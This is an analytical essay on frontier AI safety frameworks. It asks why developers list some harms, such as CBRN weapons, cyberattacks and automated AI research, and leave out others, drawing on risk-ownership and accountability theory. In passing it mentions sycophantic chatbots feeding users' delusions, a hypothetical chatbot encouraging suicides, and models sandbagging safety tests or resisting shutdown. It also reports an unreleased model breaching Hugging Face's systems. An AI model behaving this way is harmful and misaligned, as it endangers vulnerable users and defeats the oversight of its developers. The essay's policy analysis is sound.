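# Whose Harms Count as AI Risks: Risk Owners, Accountability and the Contents of Safety Frameworks

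## Safety frameworks, risk owners and the question of which harms are listed

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests its most capable models for, and what it will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Most frameworks cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act or carry out AI research with little human direction. They omit many other harms, including some that people have already suffered, and there is no agreement about why.

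If criminals use AI to break into a power company's network, the company's head of security and the government agency that oversees the sector will both face questions, because preventing such attacks was already their job. No comparable office is responsible when a chatbot user grows steadily more deluded over months of conversation. In December 2025, a group of US Attorneys General (2025) wrote to thirteen AI companies about chatbots that flatter users and feed their delusions. They demanded, among other things, that each company assign named executives to the problem. This suggests that such roles were rare, though it doesn't prove it.

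### How a framework works

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more did so later. Twelve of the twenty had published theirs by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that first proposed such policies. The twelve are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. Publishing a framework was voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one.

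Most frameworks centre on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take stated precautions if a model proves able to do something dangerous. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. If a model can meaningfully help novices to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the developer strengthens its security, restricts how people can use the model and monitors that use in real time.

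To carry out such a commitment, the developer begins with a threat model, a plausible path from the AI system to a catastrophe, and describes the ability on which that path depends. This description is the capability threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, for instance, if it can give people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available to them in 2021. The developer then tests the model, usually before release and often during training as well. It may ask the model expert questions, or compare how well novices do a task with and without its help. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must put the promised safeguards in place. OpenAI must do this before deploying a model that reaches "High", and during development if the model reaches "Critical", a more dangerous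 level, whether or not it plans a release.

The last step is a decision, and the rules for it are less precise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include most of the large US developers, separates two kinds of threshold in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The first concerns what the model can do. The second concerns whether the danger that remains after safeguards are added is low enough for the company to deploy the model or continue training it. Companies describe the second threshold in words such as "sufficiently minimize", and Bengio and colleagues point out that, unlike the aviation and nuclear industries, they rarely put a number on it. Tests also do not always settle whether a model has crossed the first threshold. In 2025, several developers applied stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model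 had crossed it.

How much danger a model adds also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's initial assessments compare against the state of the world in 2023, while Meta looks for "net new" outcomes that existing tools, including rivals' models, don't already make possible. Under Meta's approach, each new model may add too little to what is already available to cross the threshold, even as the total danger grows. The Forum calls this "risk creep".

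Not every framework has this structure. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve; Cohere and NVIDIA, for example, put more weight on the risks of particular uses. A workable definition of a listed risk therefore has to be fairly broad, covering any risk for which a framework sets a threshold or requires regular testing. Even on that definition, the lists are short. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research recur most often. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation, the use of AI to change people's beliefs or behaviour at scale in ways that harm them. NVIDIA adds unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere includes child sexual exploitation. Bengio and colleagues judge that some prominent risks, including unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent, get less emphasis.

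### Harm, hazard and risk

A harm is damage, such as a death, a blackout or a psychotic episode. A hazard is anything that could cause harm. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. For example, a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever a user tells it is a hazard, the user's breakdown is a harm, and the risk depends on how likely and how severe such breakdowns are.

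Professional risk managers often work with another definition. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a vocabulary of risk management, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces unchanged. The vocabulary defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and it concerns risks that organisations face. Taken literally, this means that a company whose product injures a stranger faces a risk only so far as the injury affects one of the company's objectives, such as revenue, legal compliance, or user safety if the company has made that an objective. The vocabulary's notes tie objectives to the needs of "interested parties", a term that covers anyone a decision affects. But someone inside the organisation still has to adopt the stranger's injury as the organisation's concern, so something anyone would call a harm can be missing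 from a company's account of its own risks.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) examines safety cases, the structured arguments with which developers try to show that a system is acceptably safe. It notes that hazards in ordinary safety engineering are things that could cause physical or environmental harm and, increasingly, some kinds of psychological harm. Some work on frontier AI sets a much higher threshold of "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". The paper uses sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, as an example of what this threshold excludes, because it could cause psychological harm without ever reaching that scale. The threshold also raises the question of whether a flaw that was always present in a model's goals becomes a hazard only when the damages reach billions of dollars. The paper asks who should decide which hazards a safety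 case has to cover, which becomes a pressing question once a regulator has to evaluate the case.

### Risk owners and accountability

ISO's vocabulary defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". An employee who will take the blame for a failure but cannot stop a product launch does not meet this definition, and neither does an executive who can stop the launch but never has to explain a decision not to. Many firms record their risk owners in a risk register, which lists each risk with its priority, its owner and the plan for reducing it. Bengio and colleagues describe such registers as common in many industries, including cybersecurity.

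Cybersecurity also has the most familiar kind of risk owner, the chief information security officer (CISO), who is the executive responsible for protecting an organisation's computer systems and data. The job is especially important at critical infrastructure operators, which run essential services such as power, water, banking and communications. These owners mostly work for the organisations that attackers target. A bank's CISO is responsible for the bank's defences but has no say over how an AI company trains its models. A full account of who owns the risk of AI-enabled cyberattack must therefore cover at least the organisation under attack and the developer whose model the attacker used, and a strong owner at one does not guarantee an owner at the other.

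The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum might be a superior, a parliament, a court, an auditor or a professional association. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only supplying information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity. The European commissioner Edith Cresson had to appear in court after allegations of nepotism, but the publicity alone did great damage to her name and career.

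This rules out a good deal of what companies call accountability. Bovens argues that transparency does not qualify, because publishing information does not put it before any particular forum that will examine it. By that standard, a framework on a company's website makes accountability easier but is not itself accountability. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also says that accountability "basically takes place ex post", after the conduct in question, whereas the frameworks deal largely with catastrophes that have not happened. A forum can still ask whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but for most listed risks, unlike harms to distressed chatbot users, it has no injured person in front of it.

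Put together, the two definitions yield four tests of whether a harm has an owner:

1. There is a named post or body. An outsider can find out which office is responsible for the harm.
2. That office has a duty. A law, a contract, a professional rule or a job description obliges it to manage the harm, so that ignoring the harm counts as a failure.
3. It has resources, meaning the money, staff, information and authority to change what happens.
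4. It is exposed to sanction. Some forum can question it and impose consequences, whether a fine, a dismissal, an award of damages or public disgrace.

The third test draws on the word "authority" in ISO's definition and on ISO 31000, the general guideline on risk management, which has separate clauses for assigning accountabilities and allocating resources (ISO, 2018). The separation is sensible because organisations often assign accountability without providing enough resources. A harm can pass some of the tests and fail others. If a company pays damages for an injury that none of its staff has the job of preventing, the harm exposes it to sanction but passes few, if any, of the other tests. The executives whom the Attorneys General asked for would meet the first test. The Attorneys General also asked companies to tie the performance measures of staff and leaders to safety outcomes, which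 is a mild form of the fourth. They did not specify what budget those executives would have or whether they could hold back a release.

"Accountability infrastructure" can refer to all the reporting channels, regulators, courts and professional bodies that surround risk owners and make someone answer for a harm. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) use the phrase more narrowly in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, to mean the tools that people use to audit AI systems. They catalogued 390 such tools and interviewed 35 practitioners, and found plenty of help with evaluating systems and managing standards but much less with discovering harms (only 45 tools) or pressing for change afterwards. The shortage of discovery tools also matters for accountability in the broader sense, because a harm has to be noticed before anyone can assign it an owner.

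### Being listed and getting a response

A company's framework doesn't always reflect what the company and others do about a risk, in money, staff, restricted access and safeguards. Listing a risk may commit the company to little more than a test. Companies also ban accounts, filter outputs and write usage rules for harms that no framework mentions. The Frontier Model Forum says many developers keep broader risk policies alongside their frameworks, covering a wide range of harms. Under Microsoft's framework, models the company rates as low or medium risk go through its ordinary Responsible AI programme. A risk's absence from a framework is therefore weak evidence that the company neglects it.

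The reasons a company lists certain harms in its safety framework may not explain how it responds to harms, and vice versa. For example, a bank's CISO who presses an AI company for help might get early access to a powerful model, as in the access programmes for cyber defenders, without any change to the company's framework. Researchers can find out which harms companies list by reading the frameworks and their revisions, but to study how companies respond, they have to look at spending, staffing, product changes and terms of access, about which companies publish much less.

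Three views compete to explain the pattern. The ownership view is that a harm is treated as a risk when an identifiable person or organisation must answer for it. The severity view, which is roughly the industry's own, is that companies list dangers that could cause sudden harm on a vast scale, provided they can describe a credible path to that harm and test a model's contribution to it. The interest view is that companies choose the risks that suit them. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) lends support to this last view by objecting that the same company decides which risks count, where the thresholds lie and whether its own safeguards are good enough.

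We would expect cyberattack to be on the list under all three views, because it has owners, it can be catastrophic, and a company that sells security tools has commercial reasons to talk about it. Better tests of the three views are severe harms without owners, and harms that have owners but fall well short of catastrophe.

No study appears to have directly tested the claim that harms with owners are more likely to be listed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It scores the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries, and finds that few document an executive risk officer. But it measures how well each company arranged responsibility for the risks it had already chosen. A direct test would take a broad set of harms, record who owned each one before the frameworks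 appeared, and check whether harms with owners were listed more often than harms of similar severity without them. Even a careful test would have few independent cases, because there are only twelve frameworks and their lists overlap heavily.

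## The view that harms become risks when someone must answer for them

The ownership view draws on ideas older than AI safety. From the 1960s onward, anthropologists and sociologists asked why people worry about some dangers but tolerate others that do as much damage. Several concluded that it depends on whom people can hold responsible. They were writing about taboos, car crashes and chemicals, so applying their work to safety frameworks requires further inferences, not all of which are well supported.

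### Who owns a public problem

In *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), the sociologist Joseph Gusfield argued that a painful situation doesn't become a public problem by itself. Some group has to persuade others of what kind of problem it is, and groups differ greatly in their power to do so. Gusfield called that power ownership and distinguished it from two kinds of responsibility. Causal responsibility is a belief about what produces the problem. Political responsibility is the obligation of a particular person or office to do something about it. In an outbreak of food poisoning, for example, doctors may define the problem, a careless restaurant may have caused it, and the city's health department may have to stop it.

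A risk owner has to answer for a harm, which is much closer to what Gusfield calls political responsibility than to what he calls ownership. A lobby group can own a problem in his sense without having to answer for anything. The ownership view of AI frameworks therefore needs the extra assumption that people who must answer for a harm also gain influence over how others describe it. This is plausible for a bank's CISO, who speaks at industry conferences and buys security products, but less so for an emergency doctor who treats a delusional chatbot user and never meets anyone from the chatbot company.

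Gusfield's main case was drink-driving in the United States. A fatal crash has many causes. The driver had been drinking, but perhaps the bar was also miles from the nearest bus stop, the road had no barrier and the dashboard was made of hard metal. Moore (2017), in *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research*, summarises how researchers and lawmakers reduced these causes to a "drama of individualism" about a "killer drunk". They attributed crashes to the motorist's moral failings and paid little attention to institutions or physical surroundings. Gusfield regarded this as a political and ethical choice that the facts alone did not require.

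The choice affected which evidence people gathered. Officials measured drivers' blood alcohol, and researchers counted the crashes in which a driver had been drinking, so the drinking driver became the easiest cause to study. The choice also left the remedies to the police and the courts. H. Laurence Ross, in *Confronting Drunk Driving* (1992), later set out other remedies, including higher taxes on alcohol, subsidised transport during drinking hours and ways of making crashes less deadly. These would have required tax authorities, transport agencies and car makers to act, and each might then have had to explain the deaths that continued.

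There was good reason to focus on the driver. According to *Drinking and Driving*, an encyclopedia article, a driver's crash risk is about twice that of a sober driver at a blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent, about ten times at 0.08 per cent, and hundreds of times at 0.15 per cent. Gusfield did not deny that alcohol causes crashes or that governments should do something about it. He argued that a true causal claim can be one of several, and that the group whose claim is accepted also determines who has to act.

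Defining the problem clearly did not produce a strong response. Courts usually treated drink-driving lightly, even though nearly everyone called it a serious offence, and Gusfield set out in part to explain this paradox. A bereaved mother founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980. The New York Review of Books reported that state legislators introduced almost four hundred drink-driving bills in a single year, and The Communication Initiative, a development communication network, credits the group with hundreds of changes to state and federal law. The facts about alcohol and crashes had changed much less than the pressure to act on them. Most of the new penalties, such as jail terms and loss of licences, still fell on drivers.

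AI companies face a similar choice when explaining a user's breakdown. If a company attributes it to the user's existing illness, the remedy is a crisis hotline number. If the company instead attributes it to how the model was trained to please people, someone inside the company has to change the training.

### Danger as a question of blame

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that nobody can attend to every danger, so people have to choose which ones to guard against, and they tend to choose those that fit their institutions. The New York Review of Books retold their example of the Lele of Zaire, who suffered from fevers, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but singled out only lightning, barrenness and bronchitis for worry and intervention. The Lele tended to trace these three dangers to wrongdoing by some powerful person.

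Tansey and O'Riordan (1999), in *Cultural theory and risk*, repeat another example from the same book. Dirty water was a constant danger in fourteenth-century Europe, but it became a political issue only when people began to persecute Jews and accused them of poisoning the wells. This false accusation gave people someone to hold responsible for the danger and drew attention to the water, but it did not make the water cleaner.

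Douglas (1992), in *Risk and Blame*, called this a forensic theory of danger, because it treats a claim about danger as a claim about guilt. In her example, a woman dies and the mourners ask why. Their community has a fixed stock of plausible answers. If they decide that the woman broke a taboo, they hold purification rites and urge everyone to obey the rules. If they decide that a rival's magic was too strong for her, they seek compensation or revenge, and if they suspect a hidden traitor, they hunt for the traitor. Each explanation obliges people to take certain actions. Some communities have no standard explanation, and Douglas argues that people there don't have to take any standard action.

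Her last observation applies quite well to chatbots. When a user becomes delusional, people can blame the user's illness, the family's inattention, the model's flattering replies or the company's wish to keep customers talking. Different people would have to do different things depending on which explanation is accepted, and until one prevails, nobody in particular has to act.

Another part of the theory fits the ownership view less well. Douglas expects people to blame disasters on someone who is already unpopular. A company that chooses its own list of dangers might therefore favour those that will be blamed on terrorists, criminals or hostile states, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. In *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (1989), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar studied how residents of Suffolk County, New York, thought about poverty, racial inequality, crime and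 terrorism, separating responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it. People's views on who was responsible affected their opinions whatever their party or ideology, and they generally disliked those they saw as causing a problem and approved of those they saw as treating it. A developer that guards against bioterrorism is treating a problem that someone else causes, while one whose chatbot feeds delusions has helped to cause the problem. The company would therefore have a reason to prefer listing bioterrorism even if both harms had an owner.

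### Building and cutting the link

In a 1992 essay, Stephen Hilgartner, who works in science and technology studies, described how a thing comes to count as dangerous. He divided a risk into three parts: an object, a harm, and "a linkage alleging some form of causation" between them. Hardy and Maguire (2020) quote this definition in *Organizations, risk translation, and the ecology of risks*. They also report his view that when people argue about these parts and redefine a risk, they can shift responsibility and change "who has the right – and who has the obligation – to 'do something.'"

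Hilgartner, in *The Politics of Risk*, a set of lecture slides, lists the objects that the consumer advocate Ralph Nader linked to road deaths in the 1960s. They include the Chevrolet Corvair, its built-in tendency to oversteer, the "second collision" in which passengers strike the inside of their own vehicle, irresponsible company officials, and inadequate regulations. The list does not include drivers. Nader and the people Gusfield studied could have blamed the same crash on different things.

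Hilgartner calls establishing such a link "emplacing" a risk and the opposite "displacing" it. Opponents can displace a risk by disproving the harm or by installing controls and describing them as adequate. An AI developer uses the second method when it argues that its safeguards have made a dangerous model acceptable to release. Specialists do much of this work on both sides because only they can run the tests that make a link believable.

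Hardy and Maguire followed one of these struggles from 1993 to 2013, over bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in baby bottles and the linings of food cans. Hormone researchers published evidence that very small amounts might do harm. Toxicologists, whose field rests on the principle that larger doses are more dangerous, used their established methods and mostly found no effect. Each group accused the other of bad science. The chemical industry also paid for research. By one hormone researcher's count, more than 90 per cent of government-funded studies reported adverse effects, while none of the eleven industry-funded studies did.

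Canada and Australia had similar, centralised systems for managing chemicals, yet their regulators reached opposite conclusions about BPA. Canadian officials decided their usual procedures were inadequate for chemicals like BPA. They brought together health and environment staff, risk assessors and risk managers, and declared BPA toxic in 2008. Australian officials thought changing the procedures would mean giving in to media pressure. They kept to the established tests and found no detectable risk to infants.

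This is a problem for any simple version of the ownership view. Both countries had an office responsible for dangerous chemicals, but only one office recognised the danger. An established owner can even make a new harm harder to recognise, because the owner's tests were designed for older harms. For instance, a company that uses cybersecurity methods to evaluate its models may get better at finding the harms that security staff already know about, but not at finding others.

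No single organisation owned the risk either. Hardy and Maguire found that each organisation turned the unfamiliar danger into one it already knew how to manage, a process they call risk translation. Manufacturers saw the threat of regulation, and retailers saw a threat to their reputations. In the terms used for AI, the retailers responded to a risk that nobody had listed. Mountain Equipment Co-op, a Canadian retailer, stopped selling bottles containing BPA in December 2007, four months before the government published its draft finding. In 2010, large Australian retailers agreed to phase out baby bottles containing BPA, although their regulators saw no danger in them.

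Clarke (1991) came to a related conclusion about the 1981 contamination of an office building in Binghamton, New York. Relationships among organisations determined which risks were acceptable more than the authority of any one agency did. The ownership view's phrase "an identifiable person or organisation" may therefore be too simple, because several organisations may each answer for part of a harm while nobody answers for all of it.

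### From an owner to a line in a framework

Together, these ideas can form a step-by-step mechanism. The earlier example of an AI-assisted attack on a power company illustrates this.

The owner supplies a vocabulary. Security staff already distinguish a flaw in a system from a working method of exploiting it, and they grade flaws by severity, so the author of a framework can describe a dangerous ability in words that outsiders will understand. The owner also has incident data, because organisations investigate intrusions and often have to report them. Those records show which routes to a blackout are realistic, which developers need to know to build a threat model. Developers can also test a model on the practice networks and hacking competitions that people use to train human defenders, and the results help them decide where a capability threshold lies.

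The last two things matter more once the developer has a worrying result. Because the owner has a budget, there are contractors who can run the tests and customers who will use any defensive tools that come out of the work. And if a model turns out to be alarmingly good at breaking into control systems, the developer can call a person whose job is to listen and who has the authority to act.

When companies wrote their first frameworks, very little of this existed for cases in which a chatbot user became delusional. Psychiatrists could diagnose the delusion, but they had no agreed way to describe the chatbot's part in it. Hospitals that admitted such patients had no duty to report the cases as AI incidents. The developer held the best evidence in its conversation records, and no outside office was responsible for requesting it.

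The mechanism relies on two kinds of influence that are easy to confuse, convenience and pressure. An owner provides convenience by making a harm easier to write into a framework, even if the company is under no pressure to include it. An owner applies pressure by complaining, threatening to sue or asking a regulator to step in. The phrase "must answer for it" suggests pressure, but most of the five steps describe convenience, which people who answer for nothing can also provide. For example, academic researchers could publish a vocabulary and a good test for sycophancy. If companies then added sycophancy to their frameworks, they would have done so mainly because it had become measurable, rather than because someone was accountable for it.

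### What the view predicts

The view's main prediction about listing is that, among harms of similar severity, those that already had an owner when a company wrote its framework should appear more often, and earlier, than those that did not. If a harm gains an owner later, companies should add it within a few revisions. Frameworks should also use the owner's wording, since a company that depends on somebody else's categories will tend to copy them. For instance, armed forces and emergency planners used the grouping "CBRN" before AI companies did.

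The view makes different predictions about response. Money, staff and special access will tend to go where an owner can ask for them and use them, whether or not any framework mentions the harm. The help should also suit the owner's job. For example, a head of security might get early access to a model that finds software flaws. Help should be weaker where the owner fails one of the four tests of ownership, so an official with a title but no budget should have little effect on what a company does.

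Several findings would count against the view. If companies listed harms without owners as often as equally severe harms with owners, ownership would not explain which harms they list. The view would be almost as weak if owners usually appeared after harms were listed, or if companies' lists stayed the same for years after legislators created new owners. It would be wrong about how companies respond to harms if they spent as much on harms that nobody could press them about as on harms with powerful owners.

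Automated AI research is a difficult case for this view. It is hard to name a regulator, insurer or professional body that had to answer for it in 2023, yet it became one of the most commonly listed risks.

### Owners found after the fact

A defender of the ownership view could reply that the companies' own safety teams owned the risk of automated AI research, and perhaps they did. But any company with a safety framework has staff who work on the risks in it, so if those staff count as owners, every listed risk has an owner and the view cannot be wrong. The defender has the same flexibility with harms that companies leave out, and can either name coroners, consumer-protection offices or psychiatric associations as owners of chatbot-induced delusions or say that none of them has enough authority to count.

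Critics have similarly called Douglas's theory circular, and she openly describes being tempted to dismiss counterexamples. She long believed that no community could survive without blaming people for misfortune. When other researchers offered evidence of one that did, she expected to find the fieldwork unconvincing. The anthropologist Michael Thompson changed her mind with his accounts of Buddhist Sherpa communities in Nepal. Her theory could be shown to be wrong on this point only because she eventually accepted a counterexample.

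For AI frameworks, the remedy is to decide who counts as an owner before looking at which harms companies listed. A researcher could choose August 2023, the month before Anthropic published its first policy, and score each harm on the four tests using only laws, job descriptions and budgets that existed by then. The scorers should be people who have not read the frameworks. Teams inside AI companies should count as owners only if they held a power, such as the ability to delay a release, before the framework gave it to them. On the available evidence, automated AI research would probably be a listed risk without an owner. Defenders of the view would have to accept this as a counterexample rather than explain it away, though it would not refute the view, which claims only a tendency.

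### How much weight cultural theory can bear

Critics have also questioned the evidence behind Douglas's work. She classified ways of life by how far a group controls its members ("group") and how firmly it ranks them ("grid"). Combining the two gave four main types, each associated with particular fears. Karl Dake, a graduate student of Wildavsky's, turned the types into questionnaires and found that people's answers correlated with the dangers they worried about, such as environmental disaster or a breakdown of public order. In later surveys, however, the types accounted for only a small part of the differences in how people perceived risks, and critics doubted that the questionnaires measured worldviews reliably.

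Tansey and O'Riordan answer that such tests misread the typology. The theory is about how groups select dangers through their dealings with one another, not about differences between individuals. This reply is fair for AI, because a framework is the work of an organisation, and a survey of personal attitudes reveals little about it. But without the surveys, the theory rests mainly on case studies, most of them chosen by its supporters. The case of the poisoned wells illustrates how blame can direct attention to a danger, but not how often this happens.

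Other critics object that the theory is relativist, because if societies choose their dangers to suit their institutions, it can seem that no danger is more real than any other. Tansey and O'Riordan discuss the Hima of Uganda, who believed that contact with women made cattle fall sick and die. The cattle really did die, and the belief explained the deaths in a way that happened to keep men's and women's work separate. Douglas later suggested the phrase "social construal" in place of "social construction", because she meant only that people have to interpret evidence, not that they invent the danger. *Defending the Conception of "Objective Risk"* (2011) focuses instead on objectivity, drawing on feminist epistemology for a conception that allows for context and does not require an observer without values.

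The ownership view depends only on the modest version of Douglas's claim. Even if biological weapons are as dangerous as the companies believe, the existence of biosecurity offices can help explain why companies listed these weapons before other severe dangers. Someone can hold this view without claiming that the listed risks are imaginary or that the unlisted ones are worse.

### Risks that create their owners

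The ownership view holds that harms become recognised as risks after someone is made answerable for them, but there are clear cases where the recognition came first. Nader campaigned against unsafe cars before any federal agency had the job of regulating their design. Congress passed a vehicle safety law in 1966, after his campaign had succeeded, and the law led to the agency that now does that job. The CISO, the ownership view's main example, has a similar history. Citicorp created what is usually described as the first such post in 1995, after hackers had moved about $10 million out of its customers' accounts. The Attorneys General who wrote to AI companies were also reacting to a harm that was already public.

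The BPA case is more complicated. Canadian officials had a vague concern about the chemical and changed their own organisation in response, which created a stronger owner for the problem. That owner then made the concern an official risk by formally finding that BPA was toxic. Douglas had expected something like this. She wrote that a community's habits of blame and its system of justice influence each other, and that both are symptoms of how the community is organised.

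A defender can accept all this and make the narrower claim that owners matter most after a harm has attracted some attention. Public alarm fades, but an office with a budget keeps collecting data and asking questions. An early scandal might explain why people first noticed a harm, and an owner would explain why it was still on the list five years later. This claim is easier to defend but less interesting, because it doesn't address the most pressing question about AI frameworks, which is why some harms never got onto the first lists.

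Careful dating could show whether a harm had an owner before companies listed it, but it could not rule out a common cause. Governments set up nuclear regulators and biosecurity offices because the dangers were terrible, and AI companies may have listed the same dangers for the same reason. Harms with owners would then appear in frameworks more often than other harms, and would appear there after they gained owners, even if no owner had ever influenced a company's list.

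## The view that severity and measurability decide what is listed

The AI companies say their safety frameworks list few risks because the frameworks are a special procedure for extreme dangers. They leave other harms to usage policies, product safety teams and ordinary law.

### A procedure for a few extreme dangers

Threat models, tests and safeguards take a lot of work, and the Frontier Model Forum argues they are most worthwhile for risks with four features. The model adds real danger beyond existing tools such as search engines, the damage could be severe and widespread, and there is a credible path to that damage, even if an unlikely one. The damage could also be immediate or irreversible, so a company might get little warning and have no time to react.

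Much of the argument depends on that lack of warning. When harm builds up slowly, a company can release a product, watch for complaints and fix what goes wrong, as most manufacturers do. That approach is unacceptable for engineered pandemics, because severe harm could occur before the company had a chance to fix anything.

The Forum also points out that governments broadly agree about the listed dangers and that international laws and norms already cover some of them, while views of other AI harms may vary with culture. This argument is partly about ownership, because a danger that international law covers usually has officials responsible for it. So even the industry's case for short lists is not based on severity alone.

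The companies do have rules for other harms. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gathers the company's bans on fake accounts and fabricated news sites into one section and clarifies its requirements for high-risk uses in health and finance. OpenAI (2026) lists youth safety and frontier model safety under separate headings in its public policy agenda. But a usage policy mainly governs what customers do, so it suits harms that someone causes on purpose. A user who becomes delusional while talking to a chatbot has usually broken no rule, and product teams and the courts handle those cases.

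### How severe is severe enough

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense to mean the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic gives no general figure for such harms and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. Anthropic also says that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important", and that its usage policy and societal impacts research address other concerns.

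Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's framework is less settled. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was still applying the 2025 thresholds in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the planned changes. It covers monitoring, alignment and security during training and does not mention the criteria for choosing risks.

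Other thresholds are lower. The Frontier Model Forum mentions economic damage of tens of billions of dollars, and notes that Britain's National Risk Register calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people. OpenAI also uses a much lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document it wrote in 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules. The risks it covers include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

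OpenAI's two severity thresholds allow a rough test of the view that severity decides what companies list. If it did, lowering the threshold from thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework to about 50 in the governance framework should add many more risks. But harmful manipulation is the only area that the governance framework covers and the Preparedness Framework does not, and OpenAI probably added it because of the law rather than because it had reconsidered how severe manipulation is. The test is rough because the lower threshold refers to a single incident, which excludes most harms that build up gradually.

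### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has published the most explicit rule for choosing risks, which it based partly on Meta's framework. It makes an ability a "tracked category", which it measures for each covered release and prepares safeguards against, if the risk meets OpenAI's five criteria:

- Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal path by which frontier AI leads to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
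- Severe: a plausible threat model within the area would produce severe harm, as OpenAI defines it.
- Net new: without frontier AI, the same kind of attacker could not achieve the same outcome at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

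A risk has to meet all five criteria. If an ability could contribute to severe harm but does not meet them all, OpenAI can make it a "research category" and work on better threat models and tests. One example is a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework applies only to specific dangers that someone has named and can measure. The research categories only partly answer this objection, because someone still has to think of a danger before anyone can trace a causal path to it.

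### Five thousand deaths, counted in two ways

The table applies OpenAI's criteria to two invented cases. In the first, a small group uses an AI model to make a chemical weapon and kills 5,000 people in an afternoon. In the second, 5,000 people die by suicide over five years, each after long conversations in which the same company's chatbot encouraged their despair, and coroners conclude that the chatbot contributed to every death. The table counts the suicides first as one total and then one at a time.

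| Criterion | Chemical attack | Suicides as one total | Suicides one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Only as a path to a single death |
| Measurable | Mostly | Disputable | Disputable |
| Severe | Yes | Yes | No |
| Net new | Yes | Depends on the description | Probably not |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

The risk that a model helps with chemical weapons and the risk that it encourages suicide differ only partly in how measurable they are. Testers can ask a model expert questions about chemical weapons, and they can simulate conversations with a despairing user and count how often the model encourages suicide. The second test measures what the model tends to do rather than what it can do, and OpenAI's criterion refers to capabilities. However, OpenAI's research categories already include some tendencies, such as deliberately doing badly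 on safety tests.

Whether the suicides are net new depends on how one describes them. People encouraged strangers online to kill themselves long before 2021, but no single product could then hold months of personal conversation with millions of people at once. The company would also have to show how many of the 5,000 would have died anyway.

The clearest difference is in the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Counted together, the suicides are severe, because OpenAI's definition does not require the deaths to occur in one event. But they occur over five years, and the company could change the chatbot after the first fifty, so the total harm is neither instantaneous nor irremediable. Each death on its own is both, but one death is not severe under the definition. The suicides can therefore meet either criterion, but they meet both only if the company counts them together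 for severity and separately for the other requirement.

A sensible reason for this result is that a company has less need to prepare years in advance for a harm it can correct as it goes along. Anyone adding up deaths also has to decide whether to subtract the people whom the chatbot talked out of suicide. But OpenAI makes no such subtraction for chemical weapons in its severity criterion, even if the same model helps chemists discover medicines.

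The reason holds only if someone notices the first fifty deaths. Each family knows of one, and a coroner may see only one or two. Unless some office collects the cases and can make the company act on them, the company may never apply a remedy, even a feasible one. The severity view therefore works best when the harms left out of frameworks have strong owners elsewhere.

OpenAI already adds up separate harms in one of its tracked categories. Part of the danger it describes at the "High" cybersecurity threshold is that AI could automate existing kinds of cyberattack and greatly increase their number. Most such attacks cause far less than hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and most victims recover, so the danger is severe mainly because of the attacks' combined harm. OpenAI could answer that automated attacks might hit many essential services at once, before defenders could respond.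 That argument depends on speed, but a single update can also change how a chatbot talks to millions of people overnight.

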